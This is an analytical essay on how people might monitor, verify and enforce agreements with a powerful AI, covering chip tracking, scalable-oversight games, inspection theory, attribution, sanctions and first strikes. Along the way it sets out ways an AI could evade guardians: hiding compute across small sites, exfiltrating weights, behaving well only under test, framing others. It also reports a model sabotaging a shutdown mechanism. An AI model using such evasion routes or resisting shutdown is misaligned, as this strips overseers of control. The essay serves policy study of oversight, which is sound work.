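Guardians could use network traffic to prevent some breaches as well as detect them. Chips that train a large model together must exchange enormous amounts of data, while a model answering questions in text sends out very little. Scher and Thiergart therefore like the idea of dividing chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to the outside. Each group could still run a model, but the groups could not easily combine to train a large one. Inspectors could check the wiring with cameras, without reading any code. Slow connections would also make it harder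 for an AI to copy itself elsewhere. Sending one terabyte of weights over a connection that carried one gigabyte a day would take 1,000 days.

Guardians could also test the AI's behaviour, perhaps by giving it what looks like a chance to steal computing power. This evidence is weaker, because models may recognise a test and behave better during it, or write reasoning that reveals less about what they are doing. Guardians should prefer evidence that the AI does not produce itself, such as a meter reading.

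Informants can reveal things that no instrument measures. Scher and Thiergart think interviews and whistleblower protections would probably work well for agreements between governments, because a secret national project needs many people and any of them might talk. An AI that does most of its own work needs far fewer people, but it might still have to pay some to rent buildings, install chips or repair cooling equipment. Guardians could offer those people a reward and immunity for reporting the work.

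AI inspectors could also keep what they inspect confidential, as a commenter on the night watchman suggested. Scher and Thiergart imagine an AI inspector, trusted by two rival governments, that examines confidential code and reports only whether it complies with the agreement. Guardians could offer a signatory AI the same privacy, which would matter if it feared that people were studying its code to learn how to retrain it. But Scher and Thiergart warn that a misaligned AI in charge of verification might sabotage the process.

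They also doubt that any of these methods would work against a superintelligent AI, which might find new ways to make chips or break the encryption that protects the keys. The methods would be safer to rely on while the signatory AI was closer to human ability, and people would need better ones as it advanced.

### How small can a hidden data centre be?

Most of this evidence comes from data centres that inspectors already know about. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the whole task into three parts. Inspectors must make sure that nobody uses monitored chips to break the agreement, that all new chips go to monitored sites, and that no existing chips stay hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten also wrote about agreements between governments.

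The "enforcement breaking point" is the amount of computing power at which a measure stops working. As algorithms improve, a smaller data centre is enough to violate an agreement, so the rules have to cover smaller sites, and a measure that worked for large sites eventually fails.

Monitoring known chips still works fairly well after this change, because inspectors watch each chip individually and can cut the power if in doubt. Tracking new chips is also practical for now, because only one company makes the most advanced machines for printing chips and only three make the fast memory that AI chips need. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first. The table shows why. Sizes are in H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip.

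| Size of the site | Power | What an observer would see |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 10 megawatts | Large cooling equipment, unusual for a building of this size |
| 1,000 H100s | 1 megawatt | Chillers like those on a hospital or supermarket |
| 100 H100s | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units |

Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could find most sites with at least about 10,000 H100s if nobody tries to conceal them. This figure rests on a single analysis, in which a computer program searching satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites, but an opponent that disguises its cooling equipment could hide larger ones. Koopmanschap and Barten say a site with 100,000 H100s would be difficult to hide, but the possibility cannot be ruled out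 completely.

Electricity records are of limited help. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide use more than 10 megawatts. Some factories also draw steady power day and night. A site that uses 0.1 megawatts would be hard to distinguish from the millions of ordinary businesses that use similar amounts.

Sales records give a rough limit on how many AI chips could be hidden. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the others, leaving around a million untraced. A million chips could fill ten sites with 100,000 chips each, or 10,000 containers with 100 each. If guardians tracked all new chips from the factory onwards, the hidden stock could not grow, so it would help to begin tracking long before anyone signs an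 agreement with a powerful AI.

Some breaches also need far fewer chips than others, because running a model usually takes much less computing power than training one. If one copy of a signatory AI needed eight chips, a container of 100 chips could run 12 copies. Guardians might therefore be able to enforce a ban on training a large successor but be unable to find a few illegal copies.

An AI might hide even a large training run by dividing it among many sites. In an example from Scher and Thiergart, a cheater splits 100,000 chips among 20 sites of 5,000. Each site, at about six megawatts, is too small for satellites to detect reliably. The split might raise the cost by 30 percent, which a wealthy cheater could afford. But a signatory AI would first have to obtain the chips, and the purchases might be easier to trace than the buildings.

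### Could a weaker guardian recognise a breach?

Guardians may have all the relevant records and still fail to understand them. An AI could hide a forbidden instruction in a million lines of code, or explain a suspicious payment so convincingly that a weaker guardian accepts it.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how often weaker AI models could oversee stronger ones. They called the overseer the Guard and its opponent the Houdini, and had language models play both roles in four games. They rated the players with the Elo system from chess. A Guard with a game rating of E_G beats a Houdini with a rating of E_H with probability

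1/(1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

A Guard rated 400 points below its opponent wins about 9 percent of the time. But a model can be better at one game than at another, so each model had separate ratings as Guard and Houdini in each game. Engels and colleagues compared these with a general rating from Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by which answers people prefer. They then estimated how often Guards would succeed against Houdinis whose general rating was 400 points higher.

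| Game | The Guard's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers must identify a secret killer among them | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge must choose the correct side after hearing two debaters | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | An inspector must notice a hidden malicious function in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor must stop an AI from escaping over five simulated months | 9.4% |

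The Debate figure is much less impressive than it looks, because a judge who guessed would be right half the time. All four estimates assume that people use a chain of overseers if that works better than a single one. In such a chain, a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which checks a stronger one still. Every check has to succeed, so three checks with an 80 percent chance each have only about a 51 percent chance of all succeeding.

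If guardians caught only 10 percent of breaches, they could not deter a signatory AI even under the good bargain in the earlier example, which needs a c of 0.40. But opponents do not always gain on overseers as both improve. In Mafia, general ability helped villagers more than it helped the killer. In Debate and Wargames, more capable Houdinis played hardly any better. Backdoor Code was the only game in which Houdinis gained more from general ability than Guards did, because they wrote more working backdoors, not because they hid them better. Engels and colleagues suggest choosing forms of oversight in which the overseer starts with an advantage and gains more from becoming smarter.

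The games leave out much of what guardians would face. The models deceived because their instructions told them to, and playing an escaping AI in a story is very different from escaping. Many of the backdoors would have been obvious to a human programmer. The overseers could judge only conversations, code and fictional events, while real guardians could also use power meters, chip registers and informants. Newer systems have overtaken some of the players, such as GPT-4o. The results therefore don't reliably predict guardians' detection rate, but they do give good reason not to make guardians depend on outwitting a cleverer AI in conversation.

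Even good oversight may fail if it has to work for long enough. Engels and colleagues consider the case where a single failure means losing control permanently. If the risk of failure is 1 percent each month, the chance of still having control falls to half after 69 months, or a little under six years.

### Why don't inspections stop every breach?

Inspections take time and money, so guardians would probably not examine everything. A signatory AI could then break its agreement and gamble that they would not be looking at that moment. Game theorists have studied this problem since the 1960s. According to *Inspection games in a mean field setting* (2015), Dresher and Kuhn developed the first inspection games in that decade with arms control between the United States and the Soviet Union in mind.

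*A quantum extension to inspection game* (2015) describes a simple inspection game between an employer and a worker. In the same game applied to an agreement with an AI, people pay the AI w for each month in which they do not catch it cheating. Complying lowers the AI's payoff by g, because it gives up something it wants, and each inspection lowers people's payoff by h. For now, an inspection always detects a breach if there is one.

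Suppose w is 100, g is 20 and h is 5. If the AI complies, it gets 100 − 20 = 80. If it cheats and people inspect with probability p, it gets 100(1−p) on average. The two are equal when p is g/w, or 20 percent, so the AI does better to comply only if people inspect more often than that.

An inspection costs people 5 and saves them a payment of 100 if it reveals a breach, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of a breach is at least h/w, or 5 percent. If the AI always complied, people would stop inspecting, and the AI would start to cheat. Once it always cheated, people would always inspect, and the AI would do better to comply. In the only stable outcome, both act at random. The AI cheats 5 percent of the time and people inspect 20 percent of the time, so they miss four fifths of the breaches.

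The breach rate depends on the cost of inspection and not on how much the AI is tempted. If g rises from 20 to 40, people inspect twice as often, but the AI still cheats 5 percent of the time. If the cost of an inspection falls from 5 to 1, the breach rate falls to 1 percent. This is a strong argument for using AI systems as inspectors, because they may be able to inspect much more cheaply than people can. The breach rate also falls if catching a breach is worth more than the payment it saves. If catching a breach prevents damage worth 1,000 in total and an inspection costs 5, people will inspect whenever the chance of a breach exceeds 0.5 percent.

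In practice, inspectors make mistakes. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) describes games in which an inspector may overlook a real breach or accuse an innocent party. If guardians overlook half of the breaches they inspect, they must inspect 40 percent of the time instead of 20 to keep the AI honest. If they recognise only one breach in ten, even constant inspection would not be enough, because a cheating AI would lose its payment only 10 percent of the time.

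People can do better by committing in advance to a random inspection schedule. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) shows that the other party will then obey for as long as inspections remain. In the example, committing to inspect 21 percent of the time would give the AI 80 for complying and 79 for cheating. People would then be tempted to cancel the inspections, since they would be paying for them and never finding anything. A guardian AI could follow the schedule anyway, provided that people could not secretly change its instructions and the signatory AI could verify this.

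Guardians with a fixed number of inspections would also face the problem in Dresher's game, where an inspector has a limited number of visits to spread over a longer period and the other party can count them. If guardians had ten inspections a year and made the tenth in October, the AI could safely cheat in November. It would be better to decide by lot each month whether to inspect, so that another inspection was always possible.

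### How often would an alarm be wrong?

Suppose a signatory AI carries out 10,000 operations in a month, and ten of them break the agreement. A detector catches 95 percent of breaches and wrongly flags 1 percent of innocent operations. On average, it raises 9.5 correct alarms and 99.9 false ones, so only about 9 percent of its alarms are correct. This share is low despite the detector's apparent accuracy because there are nearly a thousand innocent operations for every breach.

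Guardians could require two detectors to agree before treating an operation as a breach. If each detector wrongly flags 1 percent of innocent operations, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that both flag a given innocent operation is 0.01 percent.

| | One detector | Two independent detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Breaches caught, out of ten | 9.5 | 9.0 |
| False alarms | 99.9 | 1.0 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 9% | 90% |

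The improvement from adding a second detector depends almost entirely on whether its errors are independent of the first one's. A second copy of the same model would make the same mistakes and add nothing. If the second detector wrongly agreed with 20 percent of the first one's false alarms, only about 31 percent of their joint alarms would be correct. Two guardians trained by the same company on similar data might easily share that many false alarms. A power meter and an informant are less likely to be wrong for the same reason, though a clever AI could try to mislead both.

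If deterrence works, a larger share of alarms will be false. Suppose the AI cut its breaches from ten in every 10,000 operations to one. Fewer than 1 percent of a single detector's alarms would then be correct. Even when two independent detectors both raised an alarm, they would be right only about 47 percent of the time. Guardians used to false alarms might ignore a real one.

False alarms would also harm an AI that keeps its promises. One detector would falsely flag such an AI about 100 times a month, and if guardians punished it each time, the agreement would soon be worth very little to it. Guardians could instead respond to a first alarm by looking more closely, since checking 109 operations is much easier than checking 10,000. This works as long as a breach does little damage during the check. Whether guardians should ever act forcefully on an uncertain alarm is a harder question.

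### Which AI did it, and for whom?

Guardians that discover a breach still need to work out which system committed it and on whose behalf. This is called attribution. Punishment deters a signatory AI only if the AI expects guardians to identify it. If guardians detect 80 percent of breaches, trace 60 percent of those to the right system and punish it 90 percent of the time, the chance that a breach is punished, c, is about 0.43, just above the 0.40 needed for the good bargain. If they traced only half of the detected breaches, c would be 0.36, and the AI would do better to cheat.

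*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise called Robot Insurgency that shows how much can depend on attribution. Policy analysts and current and former US officials played senior members of the National Security Council in four sessions over two months, beginning in spring 2025. The scenario concerned a rogue AI and did not involve any agreement.

At the start of the game, a huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and the players did not know who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading through computer systems around the world.

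While the players were unsure who had launched the attack, they wanted very different responses depending on whom they suspected. If it was China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China immediately to secure networks and stop the AI from spreading. The United States could hardly prepare to confront China and ask for its close cooperation at the same time.

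A signatory AI could try to get someone else blamed for its breach. If it made the breach look like the work of a foreign government, people might spend the first week preparing to fight that government while the AI copied itself. It could also frame another signatory AI, and the guardians might then punish a system that had kept its promises.

The players found some measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attacker might have entered. They also wanted the government to be able to capture and study copies of an attacking AI quickly, and to find out whether an attack was deliberate or accidental. Many noted that most of the necessary expertise was in private companies. Smith and colleagues' account of what the players thought they needed is useful evidence about how officials might react. But the exercise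 did not show whether investigators could have identified the attacker within a week, because the players were given the attacker's identity in the second half.

An agreement could make attribution easier by requiring the AI to identify itself. Scher and Thiergart describe how a chip can calculate a digital fingerprint of the model it is running and sign it with the chip's secret key. Guardians could then confirm that a declared system was the one the AI had registered. The method would be less useful against an undeclared copy, because changing even one weight would change the fingerprint.

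The agreement would also have to settle who is responsible for copies that other people run. If criminals stole a signatory AI's weights and used them to attack a bank, punishing the original AI would be unfair and would not deter the criminals. But if the agreement excused the AI whenever somebody stole a copy, the AI could arrange for one to be stolen to avoid responsibility. Guardians would therefore have to investigate how the copy got out as well as what it did.

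## What could guardians do to an AI that broke an agreement?

Once guardians have traced a breach to a particular AI, they could impose penalties ranging from withholding a payment to deleting the system. A penalty deters only if guardians can impose it and the AI would want to avoid it.

| Sanction | What guardians would need | What kind of AI would mind |
|---|---|---|
| Lost payments | Control of the money | One that still needs money for its goals |
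| Exclusion from trade | Cooperation from its customers and suppliers | One that cannot make or steal what it buys |
| Revoked credentials | Businesses that check an AI's credentials | One that depends on banks and other people's networks |
| Reduced computing power | Control of the chips or their electricity | Almost any AI with unfinished work and no hidden chips |
| Restoration of an earlier version | A trustworthy copy from before the breach | One that values what it has learned since, or whose goals have changed |
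| Deletion | Access to every copy | One that cares about its survival, or whose goals nobody else would pursue |

Withholding payments is the easiest penalty to impose because guardians do not have to reach the AI. But the threat weakens as fewer payments remain. If people owe an AI ten yearly payments of 10, it risks losing 100 by cheating before the first payment and only 10 by cheating before the last. People could reduce this difference by holding back part of each payment until the end.

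Excluding an AI from trade requires many participants. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that when an AI agent's breach is verified, everyone who deals with the agent should limit what they let it do, in proportion to the breach, and restore its standing once it has put things right. The proposal is modeled on a hunting band in which even the lowest-status members could sanction Cephu, an accomplished hunter, until he rejoined the band. Nobody knows whether disapproval would change an AI's conduct. Lost business would matter even to an AI indifferent to disapproval, but any supplier that ignored the boycott could charge the AI a high price.

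Revoking credentials is quicker, since guardians can cancel a digital certificate in one step, as an IT department does for a stolen laptop. The advantage of cutting computing power is that guardians can choose the size of the cut. For example, they could reduce a quota of 10,000 chips to 9,000 for a month.

Guardians could restore an earlier version of the AI, which is as much a repair as a penalty. If the AI began planning its breach in June, for example, they could bring back the version from May. But if that version already had the same goals, the AI would lose little and might start planning again. The restored version also wouldn't remember the breach or the punishment, so guardians would have to tell it about them.

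Deletion may require something like the hunter/killer AI that Vermeer describes, because a single surviving copy could start again. An AI may resist deletion more if no other copy exists. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) cites tests by Palisade Research in which an older OpenAI model, o3, sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial trials. Models that resisted shutdown did so more often when the researchers told them that no other copy existed. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its retired models, partly because models might otherwise resist being shut down. Guardians could also preserve the weights of an AI they switched off, which would let them restore it if they had made a mistake.

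### Would an AI care about a fine?

Legal scholar Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, doubts that fines or imprisonment would deter AI agents, because agents do not value money or freedom by default. The paper is about agents that carry out tasks for users and does not discuss agreements between AIs and humanity.

Developers could try to give AI agents human-like interests so that ordinary penalties would work, but Kolt warns that this might backfire. An agent that valued its own money might enrich itself at its user's expense. One that valued its freedom would have a reason to resist being switched off, and switching it off is one of the main ways to stop it from doing harm.

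Kolt also points out that AI agents often cause harm through incompetence. If an AI exceeds its quota because it misreads the chip register, a larger fine will not help it read the register correctly. Guardians would do better to block the extra chips automatically.

Others think penalties could work on AIs that lack human-like feelings. Nerantzi and Sartor (2024) argue in *Hard AI Crime* that nobody can meaningfully blame an AI trading agent for manipulating a market, but that sanctions can still deter it because it counts them as costs. Arbel and co-authors reason similarly.

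Arbel and colleagues argue that whatever an AI's goal is, it needs computing power, which money can buy. For example, an AI that wanted to prove theorems would mind losing 1,000 chips because it would then prove fewer.

This reply is persuasive for an AI with a long-term goal but weak for one that could achieve its goal in a single act. An AI that wanted only to publish a secret document would not care about a later fine. Kolt's objection is also weaker for an AI that has signed an agreement than for AI agents in general, because a signatory presumably wants something that people can withhold, unless it signed only to gain time. Negotiators could therefore base penalties on what the AI already wants instead of training it to want something new.

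### Which copy, successor or operator should answer?

Arbel and colleagues illustrate the identity problem with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty, so a court must treat them as two people. If both twins are happy as long as either gets what she wants, Anna will confess to Betty's crimes, or give Betty her property before a court can seize it. To deter them in that case, the court must treat them as one person.

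Whether guardians should punish one copy of an AI or all of them depends on whether the copies share a goal. Suppose 1,000 copies work towards the same goal and one steals computing power for the others. Deleting that copy removes only 0.1 percent of the workforce, so guardians would have to punish the whole group. But if each copy cares only about its own task, punishing the group is unfair to the other 999 and deters theft no better than punishing the one. Researchers cannot yet read an AI's goals reliably from its weights, so guardians might not know which case they faced.

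An AI could also escape a fine by retraining itself, if the new version inherited its money but not its penalties. People could require whoever takes the assets to take on the obligations too. Even then, the penalty would deter the original AI only if it cared what its successor could achieve.

Some legal scholars would rather punish people than AIs. *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* concludes that punishing AI could deter, but that this would not justify the drawbacks and radical legal changes involved. It favors modest changes in the criminal laws that target people, perhaps with wider civil liability. The Max Planck Institute's *ai crime* project also regards only humans as fit for punishment, especially those who fail to build a legal compliance mechanism into their AI agents or who delegate to them carelessly.

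Penalizing the operator works when the operator could have prevented the breach. Arbel and colleagues ask what would happen if a Wal-Mart employee went on a murderous rampage and the law could punish only Wal-Mart. The company might screen its staff more carefully, but the employee would have no reason to stop. A signatory AI in conflict with its operator might even welcome a penalty on the operator.

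There may also be no operator to punish. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical AI that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. The paper compares it to a ship whose owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies. Under maritime law, a court can arrest the ship itself and sell it or its cargo to pay a claim. A court could likewise seize an AI's capital or "arrest" its software.

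### Companies run by AIs

Arbel and colleagues, including the two who made the argument for peace through trade, propose a legal entity called an algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, that people would own and AIs would run. It could hold money and computing power, make contracts, and sue or be sued. An AI would need the A-corp's digital certificate to act on the company's behalf, and could give other AIs limited permissions, such as permission to spend up to 100 dollars. A public registry would let banks check the certificate and investigators find the human owner.

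After a breach, a court could confiscate the A-corp's assets or dissolve it without determining how many AIs it contained. Arbel and colleagues expect this threat to sort AIs into groups with common goals. An AI that held the master key would share control only with AIs it trusted, because any of them could waste the money or incur a fine. A-corps whose managers trusted the wrong AIs would run out of money and disappear. A copy that escaped to a secret server would have no A-corp, so it would struggle to buy computing power.

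*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) rejects legal personhood for AI agents as impractical. Arbel and colleagues reply to such doubts by noting that Wyoming and Tennessee already recognise organisations governed by software, and that web browsers check billions of digital certificates.

The proposal looks useful for ordinary breaches by AIs that buy what they need legally, but it would do less against an AI that could steal computing power. It also relies partly on badly run A-corps failing, and the first failure might be a catastrophe. An AI could put its riskiest work into a poor A-corp and keep its money in a rich one, which would bring back the problem of Anna and Betty. Arbel and colleagues think registration and capital costs would discourage AIs from creating many A-corps, but those costs might not stop an AI from creating the two it would need for this.

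The human owner could also weaken the threat of confiscation by taking the profits as dividends, which would leave the AIs with little to lose. Arbel and colleagues suggest that owners might let successful AIs spend some of the assets on their own goals. Key theft is another danger, because an A-corp is responsible for everything done with its certificate, including any agreement a thief breaks in its name.

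Arbel and colleagues also claim that A-corps would check one another. A-corps that profit from trade would want to protect the legal order that makes trade possible, so if one turned against humanity, others could act together to stop it.

Other A-corps would have a motive to help guardians stop an AI that broke an agreement, but perhaps not a strong enough one. Suppose an attack would cost each of 100 A-corps $2 million, and stopping it would cost $20 million. Stopping it would save them $200 million in total, but no single A-corp would spend $20 million to save $2 million. Somebody would have to organise them and collect $200,000 from each. Many breaches would also harm people without harming other A-corps. If an AI broke its quota by buying too many chips, for example, the A-corps that sold them would profit. A-corps might therefore help guardians against an AI that threatened everyone's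 business, but guardians could not rely on them to enforce promises to humans.

### How a deposit changes the calculation

People could ask a signatory AI to hand over a deposit when it signs, which it would lose if guardians punished it for a breach. In the poor bargain from the earlier example, keeping the agreement is worth 10 to the AI, an unpunished breach is worth 100 and a punished breach is worth 0. The required chance of detection and punishment, c, is 0.90. With a deposit of 50, a punished breach is worth −50, and the deterrence condition becomes

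c ≥ (100 − 10)/(100 + 50) = 0.60.

| Deposit | Required c |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 |
| 50 | 0.60 |
| 125 | 0.40 |
| 350 | 0.20 |

A deposit of 125 makes the poor bargain as easy to enforce as the good one. Each further reduction in the required c takes a larger increase in the deposit, and an AI cannot deposit more than it owns. People could instead put up the 50 themselves and promise to pay it to the AI at the end. If an AI that cheated undetected also collected the money, keeping the agreement would be worth 60 and an unpunished breach would be worth 150, so the required c would again be 0.60.

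Some breaches would cost the AI its deposit even if they succeeded. For example, an AI that openly escaped from its data centres probably couldn't collect the money afterwards. A successful escape would then be worth 50 instead of 100, and the required c would fall to 0.40.

The AI has to trust whoever holds the deposit. If guardians wrongly confiscated it from one honest AI in ten, keeping the agreement would be worth only 5 on average, and the required c would rise to 0.63. At one in five, an honest AI would gain nothing by signing. People also shouldn't keep forfeited deposits, because they would then profit from finding breaches. The money could go to a charity that neither side controls.

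A fixed deposit also becomes less effective as the AI grows. If an unpunished breach became worth 300, a deposit of 50 would leave the required c at 0.83. The agreement could therefore require, from the start, that the AI add to its deposit as its wealth increases.

### Would guardians carry out the punishment?

Suppose an AI that manages supplies for a country's hospitals breaks its agreement and does 10 units of damage. Deleting it would not undo that damage, and would do people another 30 units of damage by disrupting the hospitals. A guardian that considered only the immediate consequences would leave the AI running, so the threat of deletion would not deter an AI that foresaw this.

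Leibo and colleagues compare AIs embedded in critical infrastructure to banks that are "too big to fail". Kolt notes that terminating an AI agent may be very disruptive if people rely on it for important work. If an AI therefore doubts that guardians would be willing to punish it, c falls. Suppose guardians detect 80 percent of breaches and are able to punish 90 percent of those, but the AI thinks they will be willing to do so only half the time. Then c is 0.36, which is too low even for the good bargain.

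An advantage of deposits is that guardians could confiscate one without shutting down a hospital that relies on the AI. People could also require every important service to have a substitute that could take over within a day. Guardians that dealt with many signatory AIs would have another reason to carry out penalties, since the other AIs would see whether they did.

A guardian could also verifiably commit in advance to punishing a violation, just as it could commit to a schedule of inspections. But an automatic punishment would go ahead even if the alarm was false, so it would be safer to automate the loss of a deposit than the deletion of an AI.

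### Leaving the AI something to lose

Guardians could use graduated sanctions, with harsher penalties for worse breaches. If every breach led to deletion, an AI that had exceeded its quota by one percent would have nothing more to lose by stealing a whole data centre. Guardians might answer a first small breach with a correction and the loss of part of the deposit, a larger one with a smaller quota, and a serious one by suspending the AI and archiving its weights. They could also delete unauthorised copies and leave the registered one alone. Penalties would have to rise for repeated breaches, or the AI might decide that extra chips were worth a small fine.

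A punishment certain to destroy the AI can also make it fight rather than surrender. Suppose guardians catch an AI that has a 5 percent chance of escaping by force, and it values escape at 100 and deletion at 0. Fighting is worth 5 to it on average. If surrender means deletion, the AI will fight, however much this harms people. If surrender leaves it with something it values at 10, it will give up.

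But a milder penalty deters less. In the good bargain, where keeping the agreement is worth 60, leaving a punished AI with 10 raises the required c from 0.40 to 0.44. If the AI had a 30 percent chance of escape, guardians would have to leave it with more than 30 to get it to surrender, and the required c would be at least 0.57. The weaker the guardians are, the more they must offer for a surrender, and the more tempting the original breach becomes.

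Guardians will sometimes punish the wrong AI, so the agreement needs a way to appeal. Leibo and colleagues observe that people trust human judges partly because higher courts can overturn their decisions and judges can lose their jobs for misconduct. An AI that settles disputes would need comparable checks. For guardians, the check might be a panel of people advised by an AI trained by a different company. After a successful appeal, guardians could refund a deposit or restart an archived AI, but they could not restore a deleted AI without a backup.

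Appeals also have to avoid freeing guilty AIs. Suppose guardians hold a deposit of 50 in the poor bargain, punish 65 percent of breaches (c = 0.65), and wrongly confiscate the deposit from one honest AI in ten. An appeals process that corrected four fifths of the wrongful confiscations would lower the c needed for the agreement to hold from 0.63 to 0.61. But if it also overturned one in ten correct punishments, the actual c would fall to about 0.59, and the agreement would no longer hold.

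### Threats of suffering

In the deterrence condition, a punished breach could be worth −50 because the AI had lost a deposit or because guardians had made it suffer, but these punishments are very different ethically. Nobody knows whether AI systems can suffer. If they can't, threatening them with suffering may achieve nothing. If they can, carrying out the threat would be cruel, especially if guardians punished thousands of copies at once. Many of those copies might have had no part in the breach, and no appeal could undo their suffering.

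Threatening to torture AIs that break agreements would also endanger people. An AI that learned that guardians were willing to torture might threaten to torture people, and guardians trained to inflict suffering would be especially dangerous if their loyalty failed.

These threats are hard to defend even if they would deter so well that guardians almost never had to carry them out, because guardians make mistakes and a threat they never carried out would lose its credibility. The threats also seem unnecessary. On Arbel and colleagues' account, penalties work if an AI recognises that it will achieve less with fewer resources, even if it fears nothing. People could therefore limit penalties to what the AI staked or received under the agreement, and forbid guardians to inflict suffering even when a harsher threat would lower the required c.

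## Should guardians ever strike first?

Guardians could attack an AI before it breaks its agreement, rather than only penalizing it afterward. A strike is preemptive if the opponent appears to be about to attack, and preventive if the opponent may become dangerous later. For example, guardians would be striking preemptively if they cut a signatory AI's power after seeing it prepare to send its weights to hundreds of foreign computers, but before the transfer started. It would be preventive to delete an AI that has done nothing suspicious because it will be too strong to stop next year.

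### The legal test for states

The best-known test for first strikes comes from a raid in December 1837. American sympathisers were using a steamboat, the Caroline, to supply rebels against British rule in Upper Canada. Canadian militiamen crossed the border and burned the boat. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, later argued that self-defence could justify such a raid only if the need was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". He also argued that the force used must go no further than the need required.

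This test is hard to pass. *The Merits of the Case*, a legal history of the dispute, quotes a historian who thought the Caroline raid itself "hardly met" Webster's requirements. The United Nations Charter allows states to defend themselves against an armed attack, but lawyers still disagree about whether states may do so before the attack begins.

The case for prevention is weaker. Most scholars today regard preventive war as aggression. The target may never attack, and there is usually still time to negotiate or inspect. Almost any state with a growing rival could use the same excuse.

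No law applies the Caroline test to AI systems, but people could ask guardians the same questions: whether the attack is about to happen, whether anything short of force would stop it, and whether the strike goes further than necessary.

### Why it is harder to wait with an AI

An army takes weeks to gather at a border, but an AI with a terabyte of weights could send out a complete copy of itself in about 13 minutes over a ten-gigabit-per-second connection. Guardians that waited until an escape was under way might have only those minutes to act. To have more time, they would have to strike earlier and on weaker evidence, which would move them from preemption towards prevention.

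An AI may also gradually become too powerful to stop, which is the commitment problem again. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) similarly argues that preventive war between states is especially plausible if a country building AGI cannot credibly promise not to use it to dominate others.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares such a race with a nuclear standoff. In its nuclear model, V is what a state gains by destroying its enemy's arsenal in a first strike, π is the chance that the strike succeeds, D is the damage if it fails, and I is a cost the attacker pays either way. If waiting is safe and therefore costs nothing, a strike pays only when

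V > (I + (1−π)D)/π.

With D at 1,000 and I at 10, a state with a 90 percent chance of success would strike if it stood to gain more than about 122. With a 10 percent chance, it would strike only if it stood to gain more than 9,100. Submarines and other forces that can survive a first strike keep the chance of success (π) low, so neither side has much reason to attack.

The paper assumes that waiting is dangerous in the race for AGI, because the state that finishes second will be completely dominated and will also suffer if the winner loses control of its AI. If waiting meant a loss of 500, a state with a 90 percent chance of success would strike even if V were zero, because its average loss from striking would be only 110. Guardians would face the same pressure to strike if they thought they were about to lose their last chance to stop an AI.

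### When would a strike be worth the risk?

A calculation shows how sure guardians would need to be before striking first. Let p be the probability that a suspect AI is guilty, meaning that it will attack unless guardians strike. Suppose a successful attack does people 1,000 units of harm, and a strike on an innocent AI does them 100 units of harm through lost services. Suppose also that a strike on a guilty AI always prevents the attack and does people no harm.

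If p is the probability of guilt, the expected loss from striking is 100(1−p). If guardians who wait can still stop 60 percent of attacks, perhaps by responding once they begin, the expected loss from waiting is 0.4 × 1,000 × p, or 400p. The two are equal when p is 20 percent, so guardians should strike only if they think guilt is more likely than that. If they can stop 90 percent of attacks after waiting, the expected loss from waiting falls to 100p, and the threshold rises to 50 percent.

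The last column of the table gives the threshold under the same assumptions, except that a strike on a guilty AI works only 80 percent of the time and the AI's attack succeeds whenever the strike fails.

| Attacks that waiting would stop | Threshold if a strike always works | Threshold if a strike works 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 11% |
| 60% | 20% | 33% |
| 80% | 33% | Never worth striking |
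| 90% | 50% | Never worth striking |

If a first strike is no more likely to work than waiting, it only adds the risk of hitting an innocent AI. Guardians therefore need to compare striking with waiting, and anything that makes waiting safer raises the threshold for a strike. They also need good evidence. The detector in the earlier example, whose alarms were right only 9 percent of the time, would on its own fall well short of the 20 percent threshold.

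The calculation gives a disturbing result when the stakes are very high. If the harm from a successful attack were 100,000 instead of 1,000, and waiting stopped 60 percent of attacks, guardians should strike whenever the chance of guilt, p, exceeded 0.25 percent, or one in 400. At that threshold, they would attack hundreds of innocent AIs for every guilty one. But the model treats p as fixed, and a policy of striking on so little evidence would change how AIs behave.

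### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

The economist Thomas Schelling described this danger in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A householder goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. The burglar would rather leave, and the householder would be glad to let him. But each may shoot because he fears the other is about to, and each knows the other has the same fear. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

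A signatory AI with the good bargain from earlier gets 60 for keeping its agreement, 100 for a successful breach and 0 for a failed one. If it attacks before guardians suspect it, it has a 50 percent chance of success, so attacking is worth 50 and it does better to keep the agreement. But if there is a 20 percent chance that guardians will wrongly delete it, keeping the agreement is worth only 48, and the AI does better to attack even though its goals have not changed. In this example, the AI has reason to keep its agreement only while the chance of a mistaken strike stays below about 17 percent.

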